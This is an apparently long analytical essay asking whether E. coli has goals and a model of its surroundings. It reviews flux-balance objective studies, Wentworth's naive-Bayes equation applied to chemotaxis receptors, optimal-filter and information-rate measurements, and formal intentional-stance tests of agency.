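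Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, use a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one substance, A, and three reactions. The first makes one unit of A each time it runs, the second makes two, and the third uses one up. The steady state then requires

x₁ + 2x₂ = x₃

and a limit keeps x₃ from going above 3. Let the third reaction stand for growth. A cell that maximises growth runs it at 3, but it can supply the A in many ways, for example with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, with both at 1, or with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.5. The goal fixes the growth and leaves the rest open. If the cell also wants to keep its total flux low, only the last option survives, because its fluxes add up to 4.5 and those of the other two to 5 and 6.

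The objective function has the same role as a want in an agential model. As with the cell on the line, it predicts nothing without the physical facts, which here are the list of reactions and the limits.

### Eleven goals and six conditions

Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007) made the broadest early comparison in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*. They tested 11 objective functions, each on its own and with each of eight optional constraints, for 99 combinations. They compared the predictions with fluxes from real cultures, which researchers had measured by feeding cells glucose containing heavy carbon atoms and tracing where the atoms went. Their model has 98 reactions, but at steady state ten numbers determine all the fluxes. Each number is the share of some substance that goes down a particular branch. They scored each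 prediction by its distance from the ten measured shares, giving less weight to errors where the measurement was less certain.

Most of the goals concern either biomass (cell material) or ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy around the cell. "Yield" means the amount of either made per unit of glucose.

| Culture | Goals that predicted best without extra constraints |
|---|---|
| Plentiful glucose, with oxygen | ATP yield per unit of flux |
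| Plentiful glucose, nitrate in place of oxygen | ATP yield per unit of flux |
| Plentiful glucose, neither oxygen nor nitrate | All the better goals, about equally |
| Scarce glucose, slow growth | ATP yield or biomass yield |
| Scarce glucose, faster growth | ATP yield or biomass yield |
| Scarce ammonium (the nitrogen source) | ATP yield or biomass yield |

No goal predicted best under all conditions, mainly because the cells excreted acetate under some conditions and not others. When glucose and oxygen were both plentiful, the cells turned 58% (± 3) of a key intermediate, acetyl-coenzyme A, into acetate and excreted it. They sent only 24% (± 2) into the cycle of reactions that burns it fully. A cell whose goal was to get as much energy as possible from each molecule of glucose would not excrete acetate that it could still burn. In the slow culture, where glucose was scarce, the cells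 excreted no measurable acetate and sent 64% (± 13) of the intermediate into the cycle.

ATP yield per unit of flux, the ATP yield divided by the sum of the squared fluxes, does predict the waste. In an invented example, a unit of glucose can pass through ten reactions and give 10 ATP, or through three and give 4, with a flux of 1 in each reaction. The long route scores 10/10 = 1 and the short one 4/3 = 1.33, so a cell maximizing this ratio would take the short route even though it gives less energy. One rationale is that making enzymes uses material and energy, and a short route needs fewer of them.

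This result is better than the one for the noisy cell on the line. One formula with nothing to adjust gave a single prediction for all ten shares, and it was the closest to the data in both cultures where the cells had plenty of glucose and something to respire with. But for every goal except the two that maximise biomass, Schuetz and colleagues set the model's growth rate to the measured value. So assuming that the cell wants ATP predicted how it routes its chemistry in a model that already included how fast it grows. They also compared many goals under only six conditions, so the goal that predicted best in any one condition may have done so partly by luck.

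A want sometimes adds little to a prediction, as in the culture with neither oxygen nor nitrate. All the better goals predicted that culture well, partly because the chemistry leaves the cell few options. The measurements were also too imprecise to reveal a bad prediction. One share, which can only lie between 0 and 1, was measured at 0.86 with an error of 0.94.

The optional constraints support Steiner more directly. With a cap on oxygen uptake, plain ATP yield also predicted the acetate. Biomass yield did so only with careful tuning, in one case with a cap of 5 to 7 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, below the measured limits of 11.5 to 14.75. With all the constraints in place, ATP yield per unit of flux could describe the cultures with scarce glucose, though it had been nearly useless there without them. The more physical detail the model contained, the less the choice of goal mattered.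 But it still mattered, because Schuetz and colleagues found that the right goal needed hardly any extra constraints.

### Trade-offs among three goals

Five years later, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012), in *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, asked whether a combination of goals would cover every condition. They compared 54 single objectives with 44 measured sets of fluxes from E. coli. Five objectives matched the measurements in at least some conditions, and they then tried every pair and triplet of these five. No pair described all the data adequately. The best triplet combined high ATP yield, high biomass yield and low total flux.

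These three goals conflict, so no cell can have the best of each. At most, it can reach a state in which any gain on one goal means a loss on another. Economists call such states Pareto-optimal, and together they form a surface. All 44 measured states lay within 0.025 of this surface, on scales where each goal runs from 0 to 1. States chosen at random from all those the chemistry allows lay much further away on average. A comparison with random states is an easy test, but the claim also passed a harder one. Mutants of another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, with badly disturbed metabolism fell well below that species' own surface, as one would expect if natural selection had brought the normal cells close to it.

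We can't tell from the surface alone where on it a cell will be. Cultures with plentiful glucose clustered in one corner, while those with scarce glucose spread out according to how fast they grew. To predict where a particular culture will be, we also need to know how much weight each of the three goals has under its conditions.

The measured states also lay slightly below the surface, where a cell is a little less efficient but needs smaller changes in its fluxes when conditions change. Schuetz and colleagues suggested that evolution favours states that keep these adjustments small. They tested this on a population that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. It had split into two types, one that grew slowly on glucose but switched quickly to acetate, and one that grew fast on glucose but switched slowly. If they were right, the quick switchers' fluxes on the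 two foods should have become more alike. Measurements on 15 clones confirmed this, and also showed that the two types did not differ in how far they would have to adjust to conditions they had not evolved in.

The experiment is evidence about which cells left more descendants when the food kept changing. The University of Groningen (2012), where one of the researchers worked, told the press about compromises that the bacteria have to reach. That wording goes beyond the evidence by suggesting that a cell weighs up its options.

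### Working backward from the fluxes

Both comparisons could only choose the best goal from a list drawn up in advance. In *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008) called finding a biologically meaningful objective a central remaining challenge for the method, and proposed inferring one from the data. Zhao and colleagues (2016) went further and tried to describe every linear goal that fits a given set of fluxes. This is close to what Wentworth had asked for, an equation that takes the cell's chemistry as input and gives its goal as output.

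Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cells that maximised growth. The method recovered growth as a goal on all three foods they tried, along with other goals that fitted equally well. When the food was succinate, for instance, the fluxes were just as consistent with a cell that maximised its uptake of succinate, because a cell short of succinate has to take in as much as it can to maximise growth. They describe this ambiguity as a limit of all such linear models, which a better algorithm would not remove.

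In the small network, a cell with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 may be maximising growth, or it may be maximising only the first reaction. Any goal that values the second reaction up to twice as much as the first will fit. Some goals would fit whatever the cell did. For example, x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ is zero in every steady state, so a cell that "wants" to maximise it can never fail. Dennett's lectern has the same kind of "want", which is to stay where it is.

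When Zhao and colleagues added noise to the simulated fluxes, the evidence for growth as the goal weakened, and it disappeared somewhere between 1% and 10% noise. Many of the shares measured in 2007 had errors in or above that range.

They then turned to real cells from Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, in which E. coli had evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations. For the ancestor and each evolved strain, infinitely many goals fitted the fluxes, but growth alone never did. This is weaker evidence against growth than it may seem, since even a small measurement error can make a cell that maximises growth appear to fall short. Comparing the strains was more useful. The ancestor and five evolved strains excreted relatively little acetate, and the goals that fitted them occupied a different region from the goals that fitted the others. One can therefore learn something about how two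 strains' goals differ without knowing what either goal is.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against reading the weights as wants. In another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, the method gave large weights to excreting pyruvate at the times when the cells were excreting it. They suggest that the pyruvate may be overflow from an overloaded metabolism. In that case, excretion would be a side effect, as sweating is for a runner, and the large weights would not show that the cells were trying to excrete pyruvate.

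### Growth that could be faster

"Growth" has so far meant biomass yield, the amount of cell material made per unit of glucose. This kind of flux balance model does not include time, so it maximises how much the cell makes from its food, not how quickly. A cell in a rich broth might do better by growing fast and wasting some of its food. Whether E. coli grows as fast as it can is a separate question, which an experimenter can test directly by changing the cell's settings and seeing whether it grows faster.

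Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017), in *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, did this with cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule that makes the cell produce more of the enzymes that take up and break down sugars and other carbon sources. An intermediate level of these enzymes should be best, because a cell with too few runs short of carbon and a cell with too many has too little protein left for ribosomes, which build new protein. The researchers deleted the genes that make and degrade cyclic AMP, supplied the molecule from outside at ten concentrations (including none), and compared the fastest growth they could get with the growth of unmodified cells.

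On five of eight carbon sources, including glucose and lactose, the unmodified cells grew within 5% of the best rate. The measured growth rate varied by about 4% from day to day, so the experiment could hardly have shown a closer match. When Towbin and colleagues slowed lactose uptake with an inhibitor, the enzyme level that gave the fastest growth rose, and the cells' own level rose with it. A goal is useful for this kind of prediction because "it will do whatever makes it grow fastest" applies even to a disturbance that nobody had measured beforehand.

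The same prediction failed on pyruvate, glycerol and galactose, where lowering activity in the cyclic AMP system made the cells grow 20 to 100% faster than they normally do. Towbin and colleagues traced the failures to how the genes for using these foods are regulated. The cell's control works well when it makes uptake enzymes in proportion to the cyclic AMP signal, but it doesn't keep that proportion for these three foods. Removing one repressor gene made the cells nearly optimal on galactose. Cells were already nearly optimal on sorbitol, but adding an extra, separately controlled copy of the genes for using it made their control worse. Towbin and colleagues call the control system a practical heuristic that often works and sometimes fails.

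Scott, Klumpp and colleagues had argued in *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis* (2014) that the way E. coli regulates its ribosomes guides it to optimal growth in different environments. The 2017 results make that hard to accept without exceptions. Deleting an enzyme that makes ppGpp, another signalling molecule involved in setting ribosome levels, sped up growth on the same three foods. On lactose, the cyclic AMP level was optimal but the ppGpp level was not, so the cell as a whole was not optimal even there.

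### Several wants, one want or a fit?

The simplest reading of the 2007 table is that E. coli has several wants and switches between them. It wants efficiency when food is scarce, and energy that is quick and easy to make when food is plentiful. This predicts something only if we can tell in advance which want will apply, and here we can, using a short rule based on the food supply. The rule rests on only six cultures, though. Three were short of a nutrient, two had plenty of food and something to respire with, and the sixth fitted almost any goal.

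A single want, for fast growth, might explain the same pattern. The rate of growth is the yield (the cell material made per gram of food) multiplied by the rate at which the cell takes in food. When glucose is scarce, the supply limits intake, so a cell can grow faster only by turning more of each gram into cell material. When glucose is plentiful, a wasteful route may give faster growth because it needs less enzyme and so can run faster. For example, if a thrifty route turns 50% of its glucose into cell material and handles 1 gram an hour, it makes 0.5 grams of cell material an hour. A wasteful route that turns 40% into cell material but handles 1.5 grams an hour makes 0.6 grams.

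This reading is better than a list of wants because it also explains the change. It requires knowing how much of its resources the cell uses to make each enzyme, which the 2007 model did not include, but this is part of the cell's circumstances and can be measured. It must still explain the results for pyruvate, glycerol and galactose. Both Towbin and colleagues and the 2012 study suggest that cells give up some speed or efficiency to be ready for other conditions. We could describe this as a more complex want, for growth now and easy adjustment later, but then any shortfall in growth can count as preparation for something. The quick switchers are reassuring because the researchers predicted the fluxes before measuring them. Nobody has done the same for the regulation of the galactose genes, where the benefit of a faster response is only a suggestion.

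In much of the later work, the objective function is openly chosen to make a model fit. For E. coli, *Identification of Metabolic Engineering Targets through Analysis of Optimal and Sub-Optimal Routes* (2013) gives ATP 20 times the weight of biomass because that combination agrees with measured fluxes, and the results hardly depend on the exact figure. This doesn't imply that the cell cares 20 times as much about ATP. Similarly, *From flux analysis to self contained cellular models* (2025) treats the cell's total amount of enzyme in two ways, as a limit within which the cell maximises something else and as the quantity that the cell minimises. Limited enzyme is part of the cell's circumstances in the first version, while using less of it is what the cell wants in the second. A change in the cell's circumstances can therefore make up for a change in its supposed wants, as we have already seen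 a change in its supposed beliefs can.

Newer methods have more freedom to fit the data. *Optimization-based framework with flux balance analysis (FBA) and metabolic pathway analysis (MPA)* (Wen, Papoutsakis and Ierapetritou, 2025) calculates how much each reaction contributes to the goal and tracks how the contributions shift from one stage of a process to the next. The more adjustable weights such a model has, the closer it comes to the noisy cell on the line, whose wants were its tumble rates under another name. *BO4IO* (2024) allows for a hidden mixture of up to five goals and tests its method on simulated E. coli data with added noise. This test can show whether the method finds a goal built into the data, but not whether a real cell has one. Even the newest of these methods, *CellTarget* (2026), starts by conceding that predictions based on growth may describe theoretical optima rather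 than what cells do.

Which goal predicts best also depends on which facts we want to predict. *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, a 2025 review, describes an earlier test of five goals on E. coli growing on succinate. The most probable goal there was to produce as little redox potential as possible, which roughly means loading as few electrons as possible onto carrier molecules. In the 2007 comparison, the same goal did considerably worse than the best ones. Schuetz and colleagues saw no contradiction, because earlier successes of this kind concerned growth and the substances that enter and leave the cell, whereas they were predicting the rates of reactions inside it. Steiner had warned Wentworth that choosing whichever model predicts surprisingly well for its size was a simple but wrong way to locate wants. In this case, it would also have given more than one answer.

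Maximum growth is a wrong prediction of how E. coli behaves on glycerol, where cells grow more slowly than they could, but it does predict how they evolve there. Towbin and colleagues point out that when researchers let E. coli evolve on glycerol, it soon grows faster and makes less cyclic AMP. A goal that was only a device for fitting data would be unlikely to predict this. The prediction does not hold everywhere, since some of the strains in Lenski's experiment moved away from the most efficient use of glucose as they evolved.

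## Does E. coli contain a model of its surroundings?

The models that predicted E. coli's metabolism gave the cell goals but no beliefs. A flux balance model maximises growth, but it has no variable for the cell's own estimate of how much glucose there is. The textbook agent needs such estimates, and Wentworth was referring to them when he told Steiner that it is completely unambiguous which systems implement a particular probabilistic world-model. He based this on "Embedded Naive Bayes", a post that turns the claim that a system implements such a model into an equation, which the system either satisfies or doesn't.

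### Adding up evidence

Wentworth's example is a network of unreliable earthquake sensors. Any of them may go off when there is no earthquake or stay silent during one, and some are less reliable than others. A seismologist who knows no statistics gives each sensor two scores by intuition, one for when it goes off and one for when it stays silent. He adds up the scores that apply and takes a high total to mean an earthquake.

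Without knowing it, he is using a statistical model called naive Bayes. This is easiest to see with odds. The odds of an earthquake are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a sensor reading multiplies these odds by the probability of that reading during an earthquake divided by its probability otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

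For example, suppose the odds of an earthquake are 1 to 16 before anyone looks at the sensors, which is −4 in logarithms to base 2. Sensor A goes off in 80% of earthquakes and 10% of quiet periods, so when it goes off it multiplies the odds by 8 and adds 3 to their logarithm. Sensor B goes off in 50% of earthquakes and 25% of quiet periods, so it adds 1. If both go off, the total is −4 + 3 + 1 = 0, which means even odds. If only A goes off, B's silence multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, so the odds are 1/16 × 8 × 2/3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

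The model is naive because it assumes that the sensors err independently. If A and B stand side by side and a passing lorry sets off both, the seismologist counts the lorry twice. Wentworth stresses that the seismologist is using this model even if the assumption is false and his scores are poor, because a person can have a model that is incorrect.

### An equation that some systems fail

Now take any system that receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on and produces an output f(x). Wentworth asks whether we can read the output as a probability, worked out by naive Bayes, that some hidden condition holds. We can if there are a number c and functions G and gᵢ such that, for every possible combination of inputs,

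G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Here c is the log odds of the hidden condition before any evidence. Each gᵢ converts one input into a quantity of evidence, and G converts the system's output into log odds. The seismologist's total is already a sum of this kind, so G doesn't need to change it.

An alarm that rings when exactly one of two sensors goes off does not fit the equation. The first sensor should shift the log odds in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the second is doing. But here the first sensor starts the alarm if the second is silent and stops it if the second has gone off. The only way to satisfy the equation is to give both sensors zero weight and read "ringing" and "not ringing" as the same probability.

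A commenter under the post pointed out that if G and all the gᵢ are constants, the equation holds for any system. Wentworth agreed that he had left out some assumptions. He replied that the simplest one is that the functions should be monotonic, meaning that they only ever rise or only ever fall. (They must be strictly monotonic, since a constant is monotonic in the loose sense.) He added that mathematicians usually assume this for convenience and that he didn't yet know which assumptions were right.

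Requiring the gᵢ to be monotonic seems too strict. A body temperature of 37 degrees is better evidence of health than either 35 or 41, and protocatechuic acid attracts E. coli at low concentrations but repels it at high ones. Requiring G to give different outputs different log odds would be enough. This rules out the constant solution for anything whose output varies, and the alarm still fails the test. But any system with a single input, such as a thermostat, still passes, because we can call whatever its output does evidence from that input.

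### Applying the test to the receptors

E. coli's receptors do combine inputs. The application of the test to them here is this report's own, not Wentworth's. It relies on the standard model of a receptor cluster, named after Monod, Wyman and Changeux, in which all the receptors in a cluster switch on or off together. Let *a* be the probability that a cluster is on, with its CheA active, and F the difference in energy between its on and off states. Then

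a = 1/(1 + e^F), so that ln(a/(1 − a)) = −F

The log odds of activity are therefore the energy difference with its sign changed. *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate* treats F in a mixed cluster as the sum of the contributions from the individual receptors. If aspartate binds only to Tar and serine only to Tsr, the log odds consist of one term that depends on aspartate, one on serine, and one on the methyl groups.

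That is Wentworth's equation, where the output is CheA's activity, G converts that activity to log odds, the methyl groups set c, and each chemical has its own gᵢ. Every attractant always lowers the activity, so the solution meets even the strict requirement that all the functions be monotonic.

The arithmetic resembles the seismologist's. In an example with invented numbers, a cluster is as likely to be on as off when there is no attractant, and attractants bind only to receptors that are off. At a certain concentration, aspartate halves the odds that the cluster is on for each Tar receptor it contains. With three Tar receptors, aspartate divides the odds by 8, which lowers the probability from 50% to 11%. Serine acting on two Tsr receptors divides the odds by 4. Together, aspartate and serine divide the odds by 32, so the cluster is on 3% of the time.

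The test can also show how the cell groups its inputs. Suppose that aspartate and its decoy, methyl-aspartate, compete for the same place on Tar, as their similarity suggests. The odds that each Tar is active are then divided by 1 + A + M, where A and M are the two concentrations in suitable units. If there is no aspartate, raising M from 0 to 1 doubles this divisor, but if A is already 7, the same rise only takes it from 8 to 9. So the decoy's weight as evidence depends on how much aspartate there is, which it should not if the two were sensed independently. With serine as a third input, no choice of G makes the equation hold, unless we treat A + M as one input. On this model, E. coli treats aspartate and methyl-aspartate as amounts of the same thing, and serine as separate evidence.

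All this depends on the cluster model being right. Keymer, Endres and colleagues (2006), in *Chemosensing in Escherichia coli*, found that their version agreed well with measurements of receptor activity in living cells. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a review, reports that Bernardo Mello and Yuhai Tu's version reproduced the responses of 14 mutant strains with different amounts of Tar and Tsr. But receptors probably influence their neighbours without always switching as a block. *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity* gives evidence that Tar and Tsr influence each other with a different strength than two receptors of the same kind do. If so, the terms would not simply add, and the cell would satisfy the equation only approximately. Wentworth holds that a system which roughly satisfies the equation is using a rough version of the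 model.

### Evidence of what?

The equation has a solution for the receptor cluster, but we can't tell from the solution what the hidden condition is. We know that the seismologist's is an earthquake because he told us. High CheA activity in the cell might mean "there is no food here", "conditions are getting worse" or "a repellent is near". The mathematics requires only that a rise in aspartate or serine be evidence against the condition.

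The solution also doesn't determine how strong the cell's beliefs are. If we double c and every gᵢ, and have G double the log odds, the equation still holds, but a cluster that gave its hidden condition odds of 1 to 32 now gives it odds of 1 to 1,024.

Even though we can see the seismologist's totals, how we divide them between prior belief and evidence is partly up to us. Suppose he starts from odds of 1 to 8 instead of 1 to 16, and sensor A goes off in about 91% of earthquakes and 23% of quiet periods. An alarm from the sensor now adds 2 to the log odds instead of 3, and its silence subtracts 1 more than before, so every total stays the same. The original seismologist thinks earthquakes are rarer and trusts an alarm from sensor A more than this one does, but nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two.

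Kitchen scales also pass. If we put flour, sugar and butter on them, the reading is the sum of the three weights, so the equation holds with G leaving the reading unchanged. We could describe the scales as estimating the odds that someone is about to bake a cake, with each ingredient as independent evidence, but nobody would conclude that they have a world-model.

Wentworth partly answers this. In a reply to the same commenter, he said he meant the equation for cells or artificial neural networks that evolution or training has already optimised. General arguments suggest that an optimised system should reason approximately according to Bayes' rule, and the equation is meant to check whether it does and with what model. Nothing has optimised kitchen scales to predict cakes, so this restriction reasonably excludes them. But identifying the systems that have world-models then depends largely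 on whether they have been optimised, and the equation alone is no longer enough.

### The network as a filter

Naive Bayes also doesn't account for time. A swimming cell has to combine a stream of noisy measurements while the thing it is measuring keeps changing. Engineers call a procedure for doing this a filter. *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering* (Nakamura and Kobayashi, 2020) works out the best possible filter for a simplified swimming cell and compares it with the standard biochemical model of E. coli's network.

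Their cell moves at constant speed along a line, like the invented cell that we used to measure predictive accuracy. The attractant grows exponentially along the line, the cell switches direction at random at fixed rates, and it measures the logarithm of the concentration with some noise. From these measurements it has to estimate the probability Z that it is heading down the gradient. The best estimate changes according to

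dZ/dt = −R(Z − p) + K × Z(1 − Z) × dY/dt

where Y is the noisy measurement with its sign reversed, so that it goes up when the concentration seems to fall. The second term on the right updates Z on new evidence. It is largest when the cell is most unsure, and K is higher when the signal is strong compared with the noise. The first term pulls Z back to p, the share of its time that the cell spends heading down the gradient. The pull is needed because old evidence goes out of date whenever the cell turns, and R measures how often it turns.

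Rewritten in log odds, this filter has the same form as the biochemical model if one leaves out the noise.

| In the biochemical model | In the filter |
|---|---|
| Fraction of receptors that are active | Probability of heading down the gradient |
| Fraction active at rest | That probability before any evidence |
| Number of methyl groups | Running prediction based on earlier measurements |
| Number of receptors that switch together | Weight given to new evidence |

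The match also fits the cell's behaviour, because active receptors lead to tumbles and a cell heading the wrong way should tumble. With the values that Nakamura and Kobayashi use, p is 0.28 and K is 6. A sudden 10% rise in concentration divides the odds of heading down the gradient by 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, which lowers the probability from 28% to 18%.

The filter predicts how fast methyl groups should be added and removed at each level of activity, which the biochemical model leaves open and biologists had only been able to measure. It therefore does more than rename the chemistry, whereas describing the noisy agent on the line only renamed its tumble rates. The predicted and measured curves both slope gently around an activity of 0.5 and fall steeply as activity approaches 1. Nakamura and Kobayashi had two parameters to adjust, but adjusting them could not have produced this shape from a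 formula of the wrong kind.

The fitted numbers are harder to accept as beliefs about the world. Nakamura and Kobayashi take p = 0.28 to imply that E. coli expects to be swimming up the gradient about 72% of the time. That would be far too high in shallow gradients, where real cells move up the gradient at less than 8% of their swimming speed, according to the measurements described below. If the cells moved along a line, this would mean swimming up the gradient at most about 54% of the time.

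The fitted R is about 0.034 per second, but measured tumbling implies a value between about 0.3 and 1. With the fitted value, the cell would be relying on evidence for about half a minute, though it keeps a direction for only one to three seconds. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in gels and other natural surroundings than in laboratory liquid, or that more receptors switch together than the 6 they had assumed. The higher estimates they cite, 15 to 20 receptors, would raise R to roughly 0.1, still below the range implied by tumbling. They also suggest that the network has the right structure for filtering but not always the right settings.

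The first of these explanations credits E. coli with an accurate model of an environment it isn't in. That may be true, but an observer who can choose the environment after seeing the numbers can interpret almost any filter as an accurate model. Testing the explanation would require measuring how often cells turn in the gut and comparing the result with the fitted value.

The filter also assumes that turns happen at fixed rates, but CheA's activity, which is supposed to be the cell's estimate, helps determine when the cell turns. An ideal reasoner would take into account that it has just decided to change course. Nakamura and Kobayashi mention including this feedback loop as future work.

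Even a perfect fit wouldn't show what the estimate is about. Nakamura and Kobayashi chose the cell's direction as the hidden condition in setting up the problem. If we had instead chosen a motionless cell in water where the concentration switches at random between rising and falling at a steady rate, the best estimate of whether the concentration is falling would follow the same equation. In Macnab and Koshland's mixing experiment, the concentration rose but there was no gradient, so the bacteria were wrong if low activity means "heading up the gradient" and right if it means "the concentration has risen". We faced the same choice with the thermostat that had a match under it.

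### A hundredth of a bit per second

A cell could make the best possible use of its evidence and still have very little information. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information E. coli gets about whether it is going the right way. They first showed mathematically that the relevant quantity is the current rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration, and that the rate at which a cell gains information about this quantity limits how fast it can climb the gradient.

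To measure the information rate, researchers fixed cells in place, raised and lowered the surrounding methyl-aspartate by 10%, and followed CheA's activity with fluorescent labels. They also recorded how much the activity fluctuated when nothing in the water changed, and tracked free-swimming cells to find out what signals a cell's own movements would produce. The information rate was 0.22 bits per second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness, or about 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second for the gradients they used.

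A run lasts about a second, and a cell would need a whole bit to know before each tumble whether it was going up or down the gradient. A hundredth of a bit would make a person undecided between two equally likely answers only 56% sure of one of them.

E. coli makes good use of the information it gets. Mattingly and colleagues found that the cells climbed at 66% (± 5) of the highest speed that their information allowed. Since that highest speed rises with the square root of the information, a cell that used its information perfectly would need about 44% as much to climb equally fast. Most of the information in CheA's activity therefore seems to reach the motors and guide the swimming.

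Most of the noise that limits what E. coli senses comes from its own signalling pathway. In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had argued that bacteria sense chemicals almost as accurately as physics permits, given that molecules arrive at the cell's surface at random. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated this limit for chemotaxis and measured cells in aspartate. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4% of the information available from the arriving molecules. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, comments that cells may not need more, and notes that in simulations an ideal cell that used every arrival drifted only a few times faster.

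None of this evidence contradicts the idea that the network is an optimal filter, because a filter can be optimal for whatever noise it faces, and Nakamura and Kobayashi say that the noise in their equation may come from the methyl groups as well as from the water. But the evidence does limit what the cell's model of its surroundings could contain. If E. coli has beliefs about its direction, they are nearly always close to a guess, and it gets up the gradient by making many turns that are slightly better than random.

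"Rising aspartate" is a fair description of what the cell tracks, but whether it tracks the proportional or the absolute rise depends on the surrounding concentration. According to the measurements, the receptors respond to proportional changes at high concentrations, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has the same effect as one from 100 to 110. At low concentrations they respond to the absolute change. For aspartate the transition comes at about 0.8 micromolar, and by the formula that Mattingly and colleagues fitted, a 10% rise has about eight times as much effect at 10 micromolar as at 0.1.

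Something can carry information about the world without having a model of it. A wet pavement carries more information about whether it has rained than CheA carries about the gradient, but nothing the pavement does depends on that information. E. coli's behaviour does depend on its information, and the cell climbs faster when the information is better. This distinguishes the cell from the kitchen scales, which do nothing with their total, but not from the thermostat. It also leaves open what the cell uses the information as a guide to. The cells in the first study were climbing a gradient of methyl-aspartate, which they can't metabolise. If CheA's activity is about food, they were making efficient use of entirely misleading information.

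### More than one consistent reading

Following the cell over time may not narrow the possible readings of its state to one. In 2021, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor defined a consistent Bayesian interpretation as one in which, if a system's state at one moment stands for a certain belief, its state after the next measurement stands for what that belief becomes under Bayes' rule. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) summarises their findings that the conditions for having such an interpretation are relatively weak and that a system with one also has others.

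Consistency is a weak requirement. We can always attribute to a system a belief to which all its inputs are irrelevant, such as a belief about the weather on Mars. Under Bayes' rule, the system should never change that belief, so the reading is consistent whatever the system does. This is the constant solution to Wentworth's equation again. Requiring that the inputs matter rules out some systems, but two substantial readings of E. coli that we have already seen still qualify. The belief that it is heading down the gradient and the belief that the concentration is falling both update correctly, by the same equation.

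McGregor and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. Following Dennett, they hold that an observer chooses whether to treat a system as an agent, and may also have a choice of how to do so. Wentworth needs the opposite to be true if we are to infer E. coli's ontology from its chemistry.

Part of his claim holds. Once we have decided what counts as input and output and have excluded constant functions, whether a system satisfies his equation doesn't depend on the observer's interests. The solution can even show that the cell doesn't distinguish aspartate from its decoy. But this shows only which differences in the water affect the cell. To say that E. coli models the world "using a particular ontology", we would also have to say what the cell takes those differences to be signs of, and neither the equation nor the requirement of consistency determines that.

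Naive Bayes was only Wentworth's simplest case, with one hidden condition and independent evidence. He also wanted to look for models in which several conditions affect one another. If a system had a separate internal state for each condition, and those states depended on one another in the same pattern as the conditions outside, far fewer interpretations would fit. E. coli's chemotaxis system has little structure of that kind, because nearly everything it detects ends up changing the activity of CheA.

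## Can a formal test tell agents from things that only behave like them?

Vapour bubbles grow as they rise through a pot of boiling water, and we could describe them as trying to maximise their volume. In an online discussion of whether E. coli is an agent, a commenter conjectured that these bubbles do not differ in kind from bacteria climbing a sugar gradient in search of food. Another added that we can fit a utility function to any sequence of actions, so finding one that fits does not help us predict anything. If both are right, we have no better reason to say that E. coli wants sugar than to say that a bubble wants to be large.

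The reply that bacteria are alive only asserts the difference in kind that the bubble comparison is meant to rule out. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) contrasts living things, which have goals, with hurricanes, which "just are", but it also reports that some biologists reject talk of agency for every organism except humans.

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, traces agency to the observer's ignorance. The better a player can predict a video game character, the more it seems like a machine. By that standard, E. coli becomes less of an agent as biochemists learn more about it. One commenter disagreed. He had written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food, and although he knew exactly how it worked, he still credited it with limited agency.

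A comment under the same post proposed that purpose requires spending energy. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the centre using only the energy of the push that displaced it, whereas a dog burns its own energy to stay with its master. E. coli is like the dog in this respect, since it powers its own motors, while the bubble grows on heat from the stove. Spending energy may be necessary for having a goal, but it isn't sufficient, since a car with a jammed accelerator also burns its own fuel and has no goal.

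### A goal for every policy

McGregor and colleagues asked which kinds of behaviour some combination of goals and beliefs could explain. In their framework, a system takes one of a finite number of actions and receives one of a finite number of sensor values at each time step. Its policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history.

This suits E. coli fairly well. Antikythera's *Survival* describes the bacterium as so small that it is effectively a point and can learn about its surroundings only from a sequence of events. For the invented cell on a line, the actions are "run" and "tumble" and the sensor values are "rise" and "fall".

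A teleo-environment is an imaginary environment that takes in a system's actions and returns sensor values, along with a success signal that the system cannot detect. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve at least one success. In one teleo-environment for E. coli, rising concentrations usually lead to food, and reaching food counts as success. This teleo-environment represents both what the cell believes about its surroundings and what it wants from them. It doesn't have to resemble the cell's real surroundings.

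Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. In one where success never happens, for example, no policy does better than any other, so all of them are optimal, including the bubble's.

An interpretation is more informative if it makes the system's policy the only optimal one, because the goal and beliefs then determine what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, that is, when the system always does the same thing after the same history.

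We can make any deterministic policy optimal by imagining a world in which departing from it ends all chance of success. For example, success might have a probability of one half on each step until the system first departs from the policy, and zero afterwards. We also have to make every sequence of sensor values possible, so that the policy is tested after every history. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while one that loses its chance after three steps succeeds with a probability of only 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. We can therefore describe a bubble as wanting to succeed at something and believing that it would lose its chance if it grew in any way other than the one physics dictates.

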